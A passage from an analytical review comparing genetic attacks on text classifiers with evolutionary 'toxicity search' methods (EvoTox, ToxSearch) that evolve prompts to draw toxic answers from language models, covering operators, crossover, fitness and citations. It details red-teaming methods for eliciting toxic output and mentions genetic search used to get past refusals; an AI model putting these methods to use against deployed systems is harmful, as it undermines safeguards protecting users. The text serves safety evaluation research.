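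It would be better to score the final answers with a second judge that had no part in selection, because the search could not have adapted to that judge's errors. Detoxify is a poor choice for checking a search guided by Perspective, since it was trained on Jigsaw's data and may share some of Perspective's errors. People should also rate a random sample of each method's final answers without knowing which method produced them.

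## What toxicity search took from the classifier attacks and what it changed

EvoTox, ToxSearch and the 2018 genetic attack all use a loop of variation, scoring and selection, and all three work with black-box access. They differ in nearly every part of that loop.

| Part | 2018 genetic attack | EvoTox | ToxSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting text | one text with a known label | one harmful question | 100 harmful questions |
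| Representation | a fixed number of word positions | free text | free text |
| Mutation | best of four near-synonyms for one word | a language model rephrases the prompt | ten operators, from one-word changes to full rewrites |
| Crossover | word by word | none | joins similar sentences or fuses two prompts |
| Fitness | victim model's probability for the wrong label | highest of six toxicity scores for the answer | general toxicity score for the answer |
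| Constraints | near-synonyms only, with a cap on changed words | the prompt should read naturally | the prompt should be a question |
| Elitism | the best candidate survives | the parent survives unless a child scores at least as high | every prompt with at least 70% of the best score is an elite |
| Stopping rule | first success or 20 generations | 10 generations | 50 generations |
| Same text, same score? | yes | not always | not always |
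| Result | one misclassified text | the highest-scoring prompt | a set of high-scoring prompts |

Some of these differences come from how long the target model takes to answer. The 2018 attack can make up to 6,160 queries for one review because its victim model answers almost instantly. The language models in EvoTox's tests took a median of about ten seconds per answer, so the same number of queries would take about 17 hours. Perturb can therefore try four words in a sentence and keep the best, while EvoTox and ToxSearch write each child without feedback and test it once.

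### Elitism and small word changes

Elitism, which carries the best candidate into the next generation, is safer in a classifier attack than in toxicity search. An ordinary classifier gives the same text the same probabilities every time, so the top-scoring candidate is the best found so far. In toxicity search, the model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt may score highest only because of one unusually toxic answer. Corbo and colleagues accept this randomness on purpose, because varied answers improve the chance of finding a toxic one.

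Three of ToxSearch's operators resemble the mutations in classifier attacks, because they replace a single word with a synonym, an antonym or a word that fits a masked position. Shelar and Desell recommend these small edits as the most efficient, and only informed evolution produced elites more often.

Classifier attacks make small edits to keep the meaning intact. In ToxSearch, small edits are useful because the safety-trained prompt generator refuses less often and makes fewer mistakes with them than with most larger rewrites.

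The ranking of the operators depends partly on the generator, and a different one could change it. Antonym replacement produced elites in 6.3% of attempts, compared with 3.0% for spelling errors, but among valid new children the rates were 6.8% and 6.4%. Most of the gap arose because 53.6% of the attempts to add spelling errors were invalid. A short program could add these errors without refusals, as in the multi-objective attack by Mathai and colleagues.

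### When the meaning may change

A prompt in toxicity search has no label to preserve, unlike a film review in a sentiment attack. In one of Shelar and Desell's examples, negation turned a question about avoiding manipulation in a business deal into one about how to manipulate someone. The new question counts as an improvement in ToxSearch if it draws a more toxic answer.

Antonym replacement and negation, which would ruin a sentiment attack, are therefore useful here, although reversing the meaning has no clear advantage over keeping it. Antonym replacement produced elites in 6.3% of attempts and synonym replacement in 5.9%, a difference that could easily be chance. Negation produced elites in 4.5% of attempts, ranking fifth among the twelve operators, but it drops to eighth if only valid new children count.

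Classifier attacks usually take synonyms from a lexicon or from counter-fitted vectors. ToxSearch's synonym and antonym operators instead label the parts of speech in a prompt, pick words at random and ask the generator for a synonym or an antonym. Shelar and Desell describe no check that the new word is either. In their examples, the "synonym" for "avoid" is "manipulated", and the "antonym" for "game" in "game theory" is "scam". The two operators may have similar success partly because the generator follows its instructions loosely.

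ToxSearch changed masked-word replacement in a similar way. BAE hides a word from BERT and rejects replacements that make the sentence too different from the original. ToxSearch gives the generator the hidden word, which should favour related words, but it has no similarity threshold.

The remaining constraints concern the form of the prompt. ToxSearch rejects children that are not questions. EvoTox asks its generator to rephrase the parent, because Corbo and colleagues want prompts that could come up in everyday use. Neither program limits how far a prompt may move from its seed over many generations. Jia and colleagues had to prevent this drift in the classifier attack, but in toxicity search it can help uncover new weaknesses.

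### Crossover between unrelated prompts

Word-by-word crossover works in the 2018 attack because all the candidates are versions of one text. If the parents were instead two unrelated nine-word questions, such as "How do I stop my neighbour's dog from barking?" and "What makes some bread rise in a cold kitchen?", taking words from each in turn would produce "How makes I bread my in dog cold barking?" These parents differ in all nine positions, so they have 2⁹ = 512 possible children, and only the two exact copies of a parent are sure to make sense.

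EvoTox avoids the problem by not using crossover. Its (1+λ) strategy keeps only one parent at a time, so there is no second parent to combine it with.

ToxSearch exchanges whole sentences instead of words. Sentence pairing splits both parents into sentences and combines those whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5. If both parents are single questions, the child can be one question followed by the other, as in Shelar and Desell's example. This operator never produced an invalid child, but only about 23% of its attempts produced a new prompt. The others presumably repeated an existing prompt or found no matching sentences. Semantic fusion leaves the merging to the generator, which failed more than half the time.

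Shelar and Desell describe crossover as safer than mutation because the changes it made to scores varied less. The standard deviation of these changes was 0.09 to 0.10 for crossover and 0.11 to 0.13 for mutation. Much of this difference may come from how they measured it. They compare a mutated child with its one parent, but a crossover child with the average of its two parents, and an average varies less than a single score.

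If all scores varied independently with the same standard deviation σ, the change would have a standard deviation of

√(1 + 1) · σ ≈ 1.41σ

for mutation and

√(1 + 1/2) · σ ≈ 1.22σ

for crossover. A figure of 0.12 for mutation would then correspond to about 0.10 for crossover, even if crossover were no safer.

### Language models as variation operators

Language models offer a way to combine texts that do not line up word by word. Meyerson, Nelson and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Crossover*, used the models' ability to continue a pattern. Their algorithm has four steps:

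1. Pick a few texts at random from the population.
2. List them one below another in a prompt.
3. Let a language model continue the list, and treat each new entry as a child.
4. Score the children, add them to the population and cut it back to its original size.

Meyerson and colleagues ran one experiment that is almost the reverse of an attack on a sentiment classifier. They started from three gloomy quotations, including Woody Allen's "Life is divided into the horrible and the miserable". Fitness was the probability a classifier gave to the positive label, as in an attack on a negative review. But they wanted the sentiment to change for human readers too, so the search succeeded when the classifier's positive label was correct.

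They used MAP-Elites to keep the most positive sentence at each of 30 distances from the original. Each run evaluated 2,500 sentences. In a control without evolution, the same language model wrote 2,500 sentences using only the three original quotations as examples. Over ten runs for each quotation, evolution achieved a significantly higher total score across the 30 distances. The total increases with variety as well as with individual scores, so it does not show how much evolution improved the best sentences. The result is still better evidence that selection helps than EvoTox or ToxSearch provides.

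When the search moved far from the original quotation, it often produced repetitive, unrelated text. One result repeated the sentence "You are the best that ever happened to me!" three times. The classifier correctly labeled this positive, but it is a poor rewrite of a gloomy quotation.

But children do not always have to make sense. In another experiment, Meyerson and colleagues evolved prompts for an image generator to make its pictures as red, green or blue as possible. Image generators tolerate garbled text, so ordinary one-point crossover, which joins the start of one prompt to the end of another, worked well. Language-model crossover did much better when its prompt also described the task, but only about as well as one-point crossover when it didn't.

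Neither toxicity search tested word-by-word crossover, so the garbled prompts it can produce might also draw toxic answers. Such prompts would not suit EvoTox, which searches for prompts that an ordinary user might write.

In *EvoPrompt*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2023) explicitly instructed the language model to perform crossover and mutation. They evolved prompts for useful tasks such as classifying reviews, and measured fitness by accuracy on labelled examples. They argued that ordinary operators change words independently and so ignore the connections between words that make a prompt readable.

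The genetic version of EvoPrompt keeps ten prompts and runs for ten rounds. For each child, it picks two parents with odds proportional to their fitness, the same rule as in the 2018 attack. GPT-3.5 then combines the parents and mutates the result. Each round produces ten children, and the best ten of the twenty old and new prompts survive. Alpaca-7b, a small language model, averaged 76.25% accuracy on seven classification tasks with the evolved prompts and 71.07% with handwritten ones. With prompts from APE, an earlier method that generates and selects prompts without crossover, it averaged 73.80%.

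Choosing the parents by fitness contributed little to this result. When Guo and colleagues chose them at random, the average score on two tasks fell only from 48.17 to 47.50. Most of the selection probably came from keeping the best ten prompts after each round.

A second version of EvoPrompt uses differential evolution and changes only the parts in which two prompts differ. When the language model could change any part, average accuracy at telling subjective from objective sentences fell from 75.55% to 69.87%. This fits Beyer's genetic repair hypothesis, which holds that crossover helps by preserving what successful parents have in common. But the averages come from only three runs, and the drop was much smaller on a text-simplification task.

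Informed evolution in ToxSearch resembles these methods. Shelar and Desell classify it as a mutation, but Meyerson and colleagues define crossover as any variation that uses more than one parent, and by that definition informed evolution is crossover with ten parents. Since it produced the largest share of elites, the case against crossover in ToxSearch applies only to sentence pairing and semantic fusion.

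### One success or many prompts

A classifier attack can stop as soon as the label flips, because a second misclassified version of the same review does not raise the success rate. Toxicity search has no comparable stopping point, and a developer wants to know how many different kinds of prompt produce toxic responses. EvoTox and ToxSearch therefore ran for a fixed number of generations in their experiments, though EvoTox can also stop at a chosen score. Their results are toxicity scores, which cannot be compared with the 97% success rate of the 2018 attack.

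ToxSearch-S goes further and makes a varied collection of prompts its explicit aim. *Distributed Quality-Diversity Search for Toxicity in Large Language Models* defines the total to maximise as

Σᵢ max f(p), taken over the prompts p in species Sᵢ,

where f is the fitness, provided that the species' leaders are far enough apart on average. Fifty similar prompts with a best score of 0.60 would form one species and contribute 0.60. Two species with best scores of 0.50 and 0.40 would contribute 0.90, although neither contains the most toxic prompt. The program pursues this total indirectly, by making prompts compete for places only within their own species.

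A search that returns many prompts also needs a reliable way to score them. EvoPrompt tests each classification prompt on 200 labelled examples, picks the most accurate one and retests it on a separate test set, so luck during the search does not inflate the reported accuracy. The search alone takes 10 × 10 × 201 = 20,100 calls to language models per run. At ten seconds per answer, that is too slow for a toxicity search, which could copy only the final retest.

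### What the citations show

The reference lists contain little evidence that toxicity search grew out of the classifier attacks, despite the similarities. Shelar and Desell cite the 2018 attack once in the ToxSearch paper, to support the claim that back-translation produces paraphrases that can get past content filters. Alzantot and colleagues did not use back-translation in that attack and mention it only as other researchers' technique, so the citation does not show that ToxSearch borrowed any part of their algorithm.

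Shelar and Desell credit Garg and Ramakrishnan's BAE paper with showing that masked-word replacement works for adversarial text, and then describe their own version of the method. They cite no classifier attack for synonym replacement.

Shelar and Desell's January 2026 paper on species cites neither the 2018 attack nor BAE among its 25 references. It draws on evolutionary computation for ways to keep a population varied, including a 2002 method that evolves neural networks in separate species.

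EvoTox has even weaker links to the classifier attacks. None of the 61 references in Corbo and colleagues' paper introduces a genetic or word-substitution attack on a classifier. The paper cites Chen and colleagues' work on whether adversarial changes need to be subtle, but only as the source of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests. This citation appears to be a mistake, because Shelar and Desell credit AdvBench to a 2023 paper by Zou and colleagues.

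Corbo and colleagues place EvoTox in search-based software testing, which uses search algorithms to generate test cases. One of their examples is EvoSuite, which evolves tests that run as much of a Java program's code as possible. Corbo and colleagues cite neither *Language Model Crossover* nor *EvoPrompt*, whereas Shelar and Desell cite both.

Other shared parts are older than any of these programs. EvoPrompt and the 2018 attack use the same formula to choose parents, but the EvoPrompt paper cites general work on genetic algorithms for it and doesn't cite any genetic attack on a classifier. Keeping the best candidate was already a rule in the Berlin experiments of 1964. Researchers have also used genetic search to get past language models' refusals, and both toxicity-search papers cite such work.

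Masked-word replacement is the only part of toxicity search that its papers clearly trace to an attack on classifiers. Other parts may also have come from those attacks, since researchers may know a method without citing it. But most of the other similarities can be explained at least as well by both fields having drawn on evolutionary computation.
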